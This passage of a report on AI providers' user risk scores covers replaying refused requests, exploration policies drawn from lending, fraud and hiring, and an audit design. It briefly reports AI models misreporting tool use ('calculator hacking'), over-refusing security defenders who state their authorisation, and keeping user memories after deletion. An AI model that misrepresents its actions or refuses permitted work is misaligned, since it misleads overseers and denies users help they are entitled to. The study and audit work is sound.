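where *r* is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* is the share of harmless ones it marks by mistake. Here that gives (4.34% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 3%. If the provider believed that *f* was 1%, it would get 4.2%, and replaying ten times as many requests would not bring the estimate any closer to the truth.

### What OpenAI's simulations show

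OpenAI already replays conversations on a large scale, though its aim is to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random messages from past ChatGPT conversations and kept each conversation up to and including the user's message. They had a newer model write the next answer, and an automated grader checked it for problems such as disallowed sexual content or lying about tool use. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check the predictions. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

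OpenAI did not build this method to study restricted users. The sample represents ordinary traffic, so it doesn't examine refused requests separately or compare accounts with good and bad records. OpenAI also removed identifiers linked to accounts before the analysis. A study of restricted users would need to keep at least a label showing the account's status at the time of each request.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still provides the best public evidence of how accurate replay can be. Across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It was less impressive where rates changed little. For GPT-5.4,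 it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a later check, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own past conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2.

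A typical error of this size would barely change the result of the worked example. If the true share of harmful answers were 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimated 3%, it would be 4.5% or 2%, and at least 95% of the refusals would still be mistaken. A 21-fold error would put the true share at 63%, and most of the refusals would be correct. The provider therefore needs to test its replay on the same kind of request that it refuses, because a small average error across all traffic could hide a large error in cybersecurity.

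Replays can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If one refused request in a million would have led to a catastrophe, a replay could make the refusals look needless because its sample included no such request.

### Requests that are hard to replay

Replay only works on stored requests, and some of the users with the most reason to complain leave none. Banned users and people who have given up on the assistant no longer send requests. For a customer with a zero data retention agreement, the provider may have a count of flags but no text. Williams and colleagues also excluded API and business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. If a provider makes similar exclusions when it studies refusals, its results may not apply to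 professional users, who are among those most likely to set off a cybersecurity filter.

Coding agents are difficult for another reason. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and letting it run a refused attack on a live system could cause the harm the filter was meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools instead. To make the simulation realistic, they gave that model the original run, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%.

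A refused request has no original run for the imitation to follow, because the assistant stopped before it did the work. The provider could use runs from similar requests that it served, but that brings back some of the extrapolation that replay was meant to avoid. The provider also has to protect the answers, since a successful replay of dangerous biology requests would create a collection of dangerous biology answers. It could keep the grades and delete the text, but then nobody could recheck the grading.

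### What the user would have done next

Replay can show whether an answer would have been harmful, but not what the user would have done with it. In the earlier example of the engineer who asks about login attacks, replay would end before she pasted in her employer's code, so a grader might reasonably mark the answer as dangerous. Replay can also make a user look harmless when he is collecting innocent-looking pieces of a larger, harmful project.

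A provider could have another model write the missing follow-up, but that model would have to guess the user's intentions from the same refused request. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, though they were predicting how often an assistant would misbehave rather than what a particular user wanted.

The doubly robust estimator can combine replay with a small random sample of refused requests that the provider serves anyway, which shows what users write next. Replay gives a prediction for all 10,000 refused requests, and the grader marks 434 as harmful. The provider also serves 200 of them at random. Replay had marked nine of the 200 as harmful, but after reading the follow-up messages the provider judges that only six were. Each sampled request represents 50 refused ones, so the combined estimate is 434 + 50 × (6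 − 9) = 284. This estimate still misses any harm that the user never mentions to the assistant.

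## When should a provider let a high-scoring user through to learn more?

A provider that refuses everything above a cut-off prevents some harm, but it never sees the outcomes that could show the cut-off is too strict. It can observe them through *exploration*, which means deliberately serving some cases its current rule would refuse. Some of these users will mean harm, so whether exploration is justified depends largely on how much damage they could do.

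A provider might give one restricted user a trial to test whether her record is wrong. To test the filter itself, it might let through a random sample of requests it would otherwise refuse, and the results can help people who were never in the sample. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing either with its assistants, so the evidence comes from mathematics and from lenders, employers and payment companies.

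### The apple tasting problem

Computer scientists call the underlying problem *apple tasting*, after Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's 1992 paper *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A worker in a packing plant looks at apples one at a time and decides from their appearance which to taste. She doesn't know at first which marks indicate a rotten apple, and she learns an apple's quality only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives spam filtering as a practical example.

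In the standard theory of online learning, a program accepts or rejects each item and then receives the right answer either way, so it can correct every mistake. In the setting called apple tasting, it receives the answer only for items it accepts, so a wrong rejection stays hidden. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes one of Helmbold and colleagues' remedies, an algorithm called STAP, which accepts a random selection of the items it would otherwise reject.

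*Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a set of possible rules as learnable if a program's *regret*, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best rule in the set, grows more slowly than the number of items. The extra mistakes per item then shrink towards zero. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, if some rule in the set is never wrong, a program can keep its mistakes over *T* items to the order of

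√(*L* × *T* × log *T*),

where *L* measures how complicated the set of rules is. With *L* at 10, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 12,000 mistakes in the first million items (1.2%) and about 136,000 in the first 100 million (0.14%).

An AI provider can't count on these figures. Any rule it uses will sometimes be wrong, since a security engineer and a burglar can type the same words. Every mistake also counts equally in the theory, whether the provider refuses a spreadsheet question or hands out instructions for a pathogen. The main lesson that still applies is that a learner has to accept some doubtful items to find out about them. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that may also choose which item to judge next. A provider can similarly choose which restricted accounts to test first.

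### Why a strict cut-off may never correct itself

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank knows applicants' credit scores but not how those scores relate to repayment. It first lends only to applicants above a cut-off score, fits a model to the repayments it observes, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is over 70%. Each simulated bank drew 10,000 scores, so a failure could not be due to a shortage of data. If the first cut-off was 650 or higher (on a scale from 300 to 820), the rule the bank learned was essentially useless. Lower first cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

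Retraining doesn't necessarily help. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a bank cannot reach the best lending rule, however often it retrains, if its first cut-off is too strict and its updates never accept anyone the previous rule would have rejected. Many learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, and a bank that lends only to very safe customers, all of whom repay, has no errors to learn from. A model that extrapolates below its cut-off might still become more lenient, but its predictions about people the bank has never served would be guesses.

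Their solution is an *exploring policy*, which meets the overlap condition by giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The bank can still accept everyone it trusts and use chance only for the rest. Accepting every hundredth doubtful applicant could also work, without using chance at all. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that data from an exploring policy are enough to find the best rule, though they warn that collecting the data may be expensive if the first policy is bad.

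In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) took the losses from learning into account. He considered a group of applicants whom the decision-maker can't tell apart and whose success rate is unknown. If the decision-maker values later rewards less than immediate ones, the best rule is a cut-off that starts lenient, when few outcomes are known, and becomes stricter as they accumulate.

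A provider can benefit from being lenient at first. Suppose it gains 1 from serving a harmless request and loses 4 from serving a harmful one, so it breaks even if 80% of requests are harmless. For a new kind of request, it thinks the share is equally likely to be 95% or 55%, which averages 75%. Serving these requests would lose 0.25 each on average, so a provider that considered only the immediate result would refuse them all. But ten requests would usually be enough to tell which share is right, at an expected loss of 2.5. If it is 95%, the provider gains an expected 75 from the next 100 requests. If it is 55%, the provider stops. The expected gain from testing ten requests first is therefore half of 75, minus 2.5, or 35.

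Wei's moving cut-off involves no randomness, and once it rejects the group, the rejection is permanent because no new outcomes arrive to change the estimate. Even the best possible rule will therefore sometimes permanently reject a good group after an unlucky start, as in the hot stove effect. Wei also proved that if the distant future counts as much as the present, the best rules always leave some chance of acceptance. A provider that expects to replace its filter next month has less reason to keep testing it than one whose records will affect users for years.

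Wei (2021) showed in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* that when people differ in a limited number of known ways, the best policy runs a separate moving cut-off for each type of person. A provider could likewise run separate cut-offs for login code, malware analysis and network scanning. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* similarly ran STAP separately for each type of action, because some were much more common than others. If a provider drew one sample from all its refusals, the most common topics would take up most of it.

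### A lender that approved rejected applicants

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) tested random release on real people. They worked with a South African company that made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. In the autumn of 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 new applicants under the normal rules. The officers divided the rest into 705 "egregious" cases, with problems such as suspected fraud or an extremely poor credit history, and 787 marginal ones.

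A computer program then selected 325 of the marginal applicants at random and instructed the loan officer to approve them. Those with better credit scores had a 50% chance of selection, and those with worse scores had a 25% chance. The egregious cases had no chance of selection. Applicants did not know that chance was involved.

Officers had financial reasons to avoid bad loans, and they lent to only 53% of the selected applicants. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these 172 loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans the officers had approved normally. The marginal loans appear to have made a profit, but a much smaller one. With so few loans, the gap in repayment could be due to chance. The officers also chose which of the selected applicants to lend to, so the repayment rate probably overstates how well the marginal group as a whole would have repaid.

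The experiment also measured what applicants lost by being refused. Six to twelve months later, those selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those who weren't, and about six points less likely to report hunger in their household, though there were signs that they felt more stress. Neither a lender's accounts nor an AI provider's refusal logs would show effects like these.

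The lender's sorting step is worth copying because it limited the experiment to people near the borderline and excluded the worst cases. The low compliance is a warning that reviewers will probably ignore an instruction to release doubtful requests if the provider punishes them for every harmful answer.

### Suspect card payments

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 conference talk, Michael Manapat explained how the payments company Stripe handled the same problem in fraud detection. A fraud model that works well in its first year may look much worse after retraining. Manapat attributed most of the decline to the first model having blocked payments that the second needed as training data, though people tend to blame fraudsters who have adapted.

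The simplest remedy he described was to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. In his made-up example, 100,000 payments score above the blocking threshold of 50, and 5,000 of them go through. If 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent, about 80% of the model's blocks are correct and the rest stop legitimate customers.

Releasing a uniform 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat preferred to lower the chance of release as the score rises, for example from 30% at a score of 55 to 20% at 65 and as little as one in 10,000 at 100. He suggested thinking of this as a budget, such as $10,000 a month of fraud that the company accepts to test its model, and spending most of it near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain.

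Stripe's accuracy estimates jumped whenever one of the rarest releases went through, because each carried so much weight. Fraudsters also try a card several times in a row, so Manapat recommended releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together. Similarly, if an AI provider drew a new random number for each attempt at a 2% release rate, someone who reworded a refused request 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The provider should instead make one draw for each account and project and apply it to every rewording.

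Payment companies can explore more safely than AI providers because they usually find out about fraud within a couple of months, when the cardholder disputes the charge. The loss from one payment is also limited to roughly the price of the goods.

### Letting uncertainty decide

A provider can serve the cases it would learn most from instead of choosing at random. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, using applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's human screeners with two algorithms. One, an ordinary predictive model, selected the applicants with the best estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other ranked applicants by their *upper confidence bound*, the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow. If the model puts one applicant at 30%, give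 or take two points, and another at 25%, give or take ten, the second applicant ranks higher, because 35% is higher than 32%.

| Who selects | Selected applicants eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary predictive model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Upper confidence bound | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms found many more people whom the company would hire. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but Black and Hispanic applicants, about whom the company had less data, made up almost six times as large a share of its selections. Even when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, it still selected more of these applicants than the human screeners did.

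These are estimates from past applications, because the company never let either algorithm choose whom to interview. Li and colleagues had to infer how applicants who weren't interviewed would have fared. The company assigned applications to screeners at random, and the main conclusions held when Li and colleagues compared lenient screeners with strict ones.

For an AI provider, the under-represented applicants might correspond to security students or people in unusual trades, whose harmless requests are rare in the data. But a bad interview only wastes an hour, while wrongly allowing a request about pathogens could do serious harm. A provider that applied the same optimistic rule to those requests would give the benefit of the doubt in the cases it knew least about.

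Another drawback is that an upper confidence bound doesn't select cases at random, so the cases it leaves out have no chance of release and the provider can't use reweighting to represent them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a compromise for insurers, who learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. A "randomized most-likely" strategy still favours the most suspicious claims but gives others a chance of being investigated. Stripe's falling release rates similarly favour informative cases while keeping the probabilities of release known.

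Recent simulations suggest that a little randomness can be cheap. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated a debt-collection business and raised the share of exploratory decisions from zero to 8% for nine months. The average score per decision, a stand-in for the business's returns, fell by $1.66 in one version of the simulated world and $1.41 in another, about 0.5% in each. The paper did not measure the full effect on cash. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) studied AI agents that decide whether a stored skill is worth running and learn the result only if they run it. Overriding some of the decisions to skip improved the predictions on average, but the results varied a lot between splits of the data and didn't include the cost of the extra runs. In both cases, a bad exploratory decision wastes money or computing time and hurts nobody outside the system.

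### A trial of seven requests

The flagged user in example A has a 16.8% chance of being a misuser, and seven clean requests would bring her below the provider's 10% threshold. Suppose the provider gives everyone in her position a trial of seven requests, and those who pass all seven make 200 more, which the provider doesn't check. Each request from a harmless user is worth *b*. One in ten of a misuser's requests is harmful and does harm *h*, and the rest are worth nothing. As before, all the numbers are invented.

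Of 119 such users, 99 are harmless, and 93.2% of them pass the trial, compared with 47.8% of the 20 misusers.

| | 99 harmless users | 20 misusers |
|---|---|---|
| During the trial | 693 useful requests | 14 harmful requests |
| Users who pass | 92.3 | 9.6 |
| After the trial | 18,455 useful requests | 191 harmful requests |
| Total | 19,148 useful requests | 205 harmful requests |

The trial is worthwhile if 19,148*b* is more than 205*h*, so *h* must be below roughly 93*b*. If the provider served all 119 people without a trial, *h* would have to be below 49.5*b*. The trial nearly doubles the harm the provider can tolerate because it removes about half of the misusers and only 7% of the harmless users.

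If an answer is worth 50 cents to a harmless user, the limit is about $47 per harmful request. An answer that helps someone write a spam email probably costs its victims less than that. Working code for an attack on a hospital does far more damage on average, even though most attempts to use it would fail. If one harmful answer in 10,000 led to damage worth 100 million *b*, the average damage would be 10,000*b*, more than 100 times the limit. Exploration can therefore suit low-severity categories but not catastrophic ones.

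Most of the harm comes after the trial, so continued monitoring helps. Suppose the provider keeps checking and withdraws access after the first request that fails the check. Each misuser then makes about one harmful request in total, and the limit rises to about 433*b*. But a harmless user also fails the check once in 100 requests, so she gets an average of 88 answers instead of about 193. With these numbers, constant checking is better only if *h* is above about 57*b*. Below that, the answers harmless users lose outweigh the harm prevented.

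The calculation leaves out what the provider learns about other people. In the earlier sample of 200 refused requests, six were harmful. If *h* is 50*b*, serving the sample does 300*b* of harm and 194*b* of good, a net loss of 106*b*. But judging by the sample, only 1.7% of the 6,000 least suspicious refusals were harmful. Serving all of those would do 5,900*b* of good and 5,000*b* of harm, a gain of 900*b* every month. Serving all 10,000 would lose 5,300*b*, so the provider needs the sample to find out where to stop. The 1.7% estimate is based on only two harmful requests among the 120 sampled from that group, so the provider should probably collect more data before changing the filter.

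### Patient attackers

A misuser who knows about the trial can behave well until it ends. If all 20 misusers do this, they all pass and then make 400 harmful requests, and the limit falls from 93*b* to 48*b*. The trial is then slightly worse than serving everybody, because it removes only harmless people.

Continued monitoring answers part of this objection. If access ends at the first harmful request, a misuser who waited through the trial still gets only about one such request, so the limit remains about 433*b*. An attacker also loses time by waiting, and if OpenAI is right that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, the provider has many chances to catch one in progress. Valdrighi and colleagues cite relevant learning methods, designed for applicants who change how they appear without changing whether they would repay. These methods limit total regret, but the original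 version covers only simple linear rules.

None of this helps if the attacker needs only one answer. He can ask about recipes and spreadsheets for a year and then request the missing step for a weapon. By the time monitoring detects the request, he already has the answer. For such harms, a clean trial is very weak evidence that a user is safe, and a provider should not relax its safeguards because of it.

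Attackers can also open many accounts and keep the ones that pass. Stripe reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on its network are linked to multi-account abuse. Much of this is probably people collecting free credits, but attackers could collect trials the same way. A provider could limit trials to accounts with some history or a payment method, though this would exclude some harmless newcomers. Identity checks would make the limit harder to evade, but they have the disadvantages already described.

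### Risks to other people

The inequality 19,148*b* > 205*h* compares benefits to users with harms to others as if the same people received both. Unlike patients in a medical trial, who can agree to a risk, someone who receives a fraudulent email because a provider wanted to test its filter has not agreed to any risk.

One reply is that the provider already takes such risks. In example A, it serves people with a 9% chance of being misusers, and a trial extends this to people with a 16.8% chance. Refusals can also hurt outsiders, for instance if a security engineer can't repair a flaw that exposes her customers. A provider can give harm to others extra weight in the calculation. If it counts each unit of harm to a bystander five times, the limit for the trial falls from 93*b* to 19*b*.

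These replies are persuasive when the harm is small and can be put right, as when a company refunds a fraudulent payment or deletes a spam campaign. They fail when an assistant helps a stalker find a victim's address, because no benefit to other users compensates the victim. A provider should not let high-scoring users through to learn more when the possible harm would fall heavily on one identifiable person, even if the average harm looks low.

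### Treating similar users differently

With random release, two people with the same record can send the same request and only one gets an answer, which is arbitrary from the point of view of the person refused.

A fixed cut-off is also arbitrary, because a tiny difference in score can decide who stays restricted. A lottery at least gives everyone with the same record the same chance. The provider can also rotate the draw so that each restricted account gets a turn within a known period.

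A provider doesn't strictly need to choose users at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner can succeed without chance, at least when some rule is never wrong. Wei's moving cut-off gives the same answer to everyone of the same type at the same time, and the seven-request trial is offered to everyone with the same score. A provider therefore needs a lottery mainly to measure how well its filter works, for which a small one is enough. Karlan and Zinman's applicants did not know about the experiment, partly because knowing might have changed their behaviour. A provider could tell all its users that it sometimes samples refused requests, without telling them when they are in the sample.

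### Ways to release less

A provider can often learn something about a user it doubts without giving her everything she asks for. The assistant might give a *partial answer*, explaining how attacks on a login page work without writing the attack. The conversation then continues, and the engineer has a reason to paste in her employer's code and ask for a patch.

Suppose a partial answer is worth half as much as a full one to a harmless user and gives a misuser a tenth of the help. The limit for serving the whole group without a trial then rises from 49.5*b* to about 250*b*. But if the provider gives partial answers only during the seven-request trial and full answers afterwards, the limit for the trial rises only from 93*b* to 98*b*, because misusers do most of their damage later. Partial answers are more useful if the provider keeps giving them to users it remains unsure about.

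Giving the user a weaker model, such as the one Claude Code falls back on, works in much the same way. The provider still gets evidence of what she wants from her follow-up messages. But it learns little about what the stronger model would have produced, and a user whose work needs the stronger model may gain almost nothing.

With human review, the provider releases no answers until a person has looked at the case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) develops the general idea of a rule that passes a case to a human expert or a trusted default when the evidence is weak. The main obstacle is cost. If a review costs $5 and an answer is worth 50 cents to the user, it makes no sense to review single requests, but it makes much more sense to review her account once before she makes 200 requests worth $100 in total.

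Letting the record expire takes the least work of the alternatives because it needs neither reviewers nor a lottery, and users can know when their restriction will end. But in example A, if nobody checks what users do next, it amounts to serving all 119 people, including misusers, with a limit of 49.5*b*. The provider also learns nothing from expiry unless it records how formerly restricted users behave and compares them with similar users who are still restricted.

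### A proposal for three levels of severity

The table sets out a proposed policy that combines these methods. No AI provider has tested it, and the details would depend on a provider's own data.

| Harm from one bad answer | Examples | What doubtful users get | How the provider limits the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and reversible | Spam, crude insults | A short trial for every restricted user | Checks after the trial if the harm justifies them; records that expire |
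| Moderate | Code that tests a login page for weaknesses | Partial answers or a weaker model; full answers for a few randomly chosen accounts | Continued monitoring, a monthly budget for harm, and no release above a top score |
| Catastrophic, or severe for one person | Pathogen design, attacks on a power grid, stalking | No release for the sake of learning | Human review and vetted access; offline replay to find mistaken refusals |

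At the low level, the provider can also release a random sample of about 2% of refused requests to test the filter. At the moderate level, the chance of release should fall as the score rises, as it did at Stripe. It should reach zero for the clearest cases, as it did for the South African lender's 705 egregious applicants. The number of releases depends on how many harmful answers the provider will accept. If it accepts six a month and expects 3% of releases to be harmful, it can release 200 requests a month. It should fix that number in advance, since stopping at the sixth harmful answer would distort the estimate.

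When the possible harm is catastrophic, the provider can limit the burden on harmless users by restricting them only on the topic that raised the flag. Someone flagged for a question about viruses could then still get help with her spreadsheets.

The policy depends on sorting requests correctly by severity. Suppose a harmful answer at the low level does 10*b* of harm, but one in 1,000 of the harmful requests there belongs at the catastrophic level and does a million *b*. The average harm is then about 1,010*b*, more than ten times the limit for the trial. If only one in 100,000 is misclassified, the average is 20*b* and the trial is worthwhile. Before it releases anyone, a provider needs good evidence that serious requests are almost never placed at the low level.

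## What should an audit of user risk scores test?

Before a provider can fix its user risk records, it has to know whether they keep harmless people restricted. The audit proposed here has five tests, and no AI provider has published results from anything like it. An auditor could start with the tests on restriction times and training labels, because both can begin without anyone reading a conversation. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

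| Test | Data needed | Calculation | Result that would indicate a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time under restriction | Dates when each account entered and left the restricted state; requests per week | Share of accounts that leave each week, for light and heavy users separately | Heavy users rarely leave, even those whom blind reviewers judge harmless |
| Two filters on the same traffic | Stored requests from restricted accounts; both filters | Share of new flags that only the strict filter raises; clearing dates recalculated from the normal filter's flags | Many harmless accounts would have left earlier |
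| Blind review | A random sample of accounts, with their status hidden | Share judged harmless among new and long-standing restrictions | The share does not fall as restrictions get longer |
| Retries | Order and text of requests and refusals | Share of new flags on rewordings of a refused request; clearing dates recalculated with each question counted once | Many harmless accounts would have left earlier |
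| Training labels | The origin of each label used to train the filter | Share of "harmful" labels that rest only on an earlier filter's verdict; errors of a filter retrained without them | The retrained filter flags fewer harmless requests |

### How long restrictions last

An auditor should follow every account that enters the restricted state in a given month. A snapshot of the accounts restricted today would overstate how long restrictions last, because it is far more likely to include a long restriction than a short one. Suppose that each week 99 accounts enter for one week and one enters for a year. Only 1% of restrictions last a year, but on any given day they make up 52 of the 151 in force, or 34%. An average over finished restrictions would understate the length, because it leaves out accounts that are still restricted.

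In example B, 19% of harmless users who send 20 requests a week would still be restricted after eight weeks, compared with 99.8% of those who send 100. Such a gap would show that the clearing rule penalizes heavy use. Slow exits alone are much weaker evidence, since a good system should restrict misusers for a long time. The weekly exit rate can also fall without a self-reinforcing loop, as harmless users leave restriction and misusers remain. The auditor should separate users who cleared their record while using the assistant from those who stopped using it, because inactivity alone can satisfy a clearing rule.

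The auditor also needs to know which version of the filter raised each flag. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. A security engineer could have received many more flags after switching models, even if her work stayed the same.

### What the strict filter adds

In the earlier example, the strict filter flags a harmless user eight times per 100 requests, while the normal filter flags her once. Seven of her eight flags, or 88%, are therefore due to the stricter filter alone. For the misuser whose flags rise from ten to 30, the share is 67%. A high share shows that the strict filter inflates the record, not that the user is harmless.

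A more useful test is to rerun the clearing rule, week by week, with only the normal filter's flags. Suppose 1,000 accounts are still under restriction after eight weeks, and 600 of them would have been cleared by then under the normal filter. If blind review finds that 80% of those 600 are harmless, the strict filter is keeping about 480 harmless users under restriction. If the provider already ignores the strict filter's flags when it decides whom to clear, the rerun will clear the same accounts, however many extra flags the strict filter raises.

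The rerun is only an approximation, because restricted users may have reworded or given up on requests they would have sent with normal access.

### How many accounts to review

For the blind review, reviewers read a random sample of accounts and judge whether each user seems to mean harm. The auditor should mix in unrestricted accounts and hide the assistant's answers, since a run of refusals would reveal an account's status. Hiding the answers also deprives the reviewers of some context.

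If the auditor expects a share *p* of restricted accounts to be harmless and wants a 95% margin of error of *d*, she needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

accounts. The formula gives its largest answer when *p* is 0.5, so she can use that value if she has no idea what to expect. A margin of five percentage points then takes 385 accounts, a margin of ten takes 97, and a margin of three takes 1,068. The total number of restricted accounts hardly matters unless it is small. The auditor needs 385 whether there are 100,000 or a million, and 323 if there are only 2,000.

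This sample measures how many restrictions are mistaken, but not whether the mistakes last. If the record is working, harmless users should have their restrictions lifted sooner than misusers, so the harmless share should be lower among accounts restricted for months than among newly restricted accounts. In example A, where nobody's score can fall, the harmless share of restricted users is 83% on the first day and still 83% a year later.

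To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

accounts in each group, or 770 in total. With 385 unrestricted accounts mixed in, the reviewers would read 1,155.

Reviewers sometimes can't tell what a user intends, so the auditor should let them mark an account as undecided. If they judge 200 of 385 accounts harmless and 120 harmful, and can't decide about the other 65, the auditor should report that between 52% and 69% are harmless, before allowing for sampling error.

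### Flags from retries

Suppose a restricted user asks three questions, rewords each one three times after a refusal, and gets a flag every time. Nine of her 12 flags come from retries. If the provider counted each question once, she would have three flags and might meet the clearing rule. Attackers reword their requests too, so the recount matters mainly for accounts that the blind reviewers judged harmless. Someone who can't see the flags should decide which requests are rewordings.

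Explaining a harmless purpose may make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending live computer systems in an American competition. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing those statements from the same tasks lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

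A refusal can also affect the next answer without any stored record. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine production models. Three complied less often with a request if they had just refused a larger version of it, while four complied more often. The auditor should therefore count retries in the same conversation separately from retries in a new one.

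### Verdicts that become training data

OpenAI says GPT-5.6's biology safety training data included examples from real traffic. It trained the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that their errors would be less correlated. This should make it harder for one system's mistakes to spread to the other, but OpenAI does not say who or what labelled the examples from real traffic. Anthropic uses feedback from Claude's behaviour after release to improve safety, and some of its classifiers are specially trained versions of Claude. Anthropic does not say whether it uses a classifier's past verdicts to train the next one.

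An auditor with access to the training records can count the labels that rest only on an old verdict. She can have the provider retrain the filter without them and run both versions on a fixed set of requests that people have checked independently. If the current filter flags 60 of 2,000 harmless requests and the retrained one flags 35, the current filter is probably repeating mistakes in the old verdicts. The set should also include harmful requests, to test whether the retrained filter misses more of them.

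The auditor should also examine the test set. OpenAI evaluated its GPT-5.6 monitors partly on conversations that its own investigators had found. Such conversations over-represent the kinds of misuse that OpenAI already knows how to find, so the auditor should add a random sample of ordinary traffic.

### What outsiders can test with matched accounts

Outsiders who can't see a user's risk record can still test for its effects by opening pairs of accounts on the same plan in the same country and giving them different histories. For two weeks, one account asks for help with spreadsheets, while the other asks equally harmless questions about login security that tend to trigger filters. Both then send the same harmless test requests in new conversations. If the second account gets more refusals, longer delays or a weaker model, its history has probably affected its service.

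The researchers can then stop the security questions and repeat the test weekly to see how long recovery takes. A third account that rewords every refused request would show whether retrying delays recovery.

Suppose a flagged history raises the refusal rate from 5% to 10%. Detecting this would take about 430 test requests per group if the requests were independent, but requests from the same account share its record, so their outcomes are correlated. With 20 requests per account and a correlation of 0.2, an audit needs 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many requests, or about 104 accounts per group.

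Running that many accounts is hard. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that only 826 of 1,120 planned test accounts could be deployed because of verification failures. If one kind of account fails more often than the other, the remaining accounts no longer match.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, studied the memory of five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Even with two invented personas, they needed about 400 hours of running time over two months. They had to solve CAPTCHAs by hand and dropped Grok because its bot detection blocked reliable automation. They could not use the companies' APIs, which lack the long-term memory they wanted to test.

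Jarin and colleagues' findings also make differences between twins harder to interpret, because an assistant may be responding to something it remembers about a user rather than to a risk record. They found that the memory users could see contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. All five assistants still revealed some personal details 48 hours after the researchers had deleted everything they could, so clearing an assistant's memory doesn't rule memory out as a cause. Researchers could also describe the flagged history in the first message of a fresh account. If that alone produces the same refusals, a risk record is not needed to explain them.

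Test accounts are also simpler than real ones. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users to paste the same questions into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in users' accounts. The study did not cover refusals, but a few weeks of scripted messages may be as poor a substitute for years of real use as the API was. If twin accounts get the same treatment, their histories may have been too short or too mild to trigger a restriction.

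### How a stated identity changes refusals

Most published studies vary what a user says about herself, which is much easier than varying her account's history. These studies can show who is likely to be refused initially, but not whether a stored record then keeps that person restricted.

In an early example, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, with more than 225,000 requests. Each request followed a short introduction from an invented user. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of requests for conservative political arguments when the persona was liberal and 44% when it was conservative. It refused requests for prohibited information more often from younger, female and Asian-American personas. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, got more refusals than Philadelphia Eagles fans in every category.

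ChatGPT wrote the introductions in sets of five. Two sets for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates for prohibited information, so some of the differences between groups may come from the particular introductions used. The experiment cost around $1,400, so outsiders can afford this kind of test.

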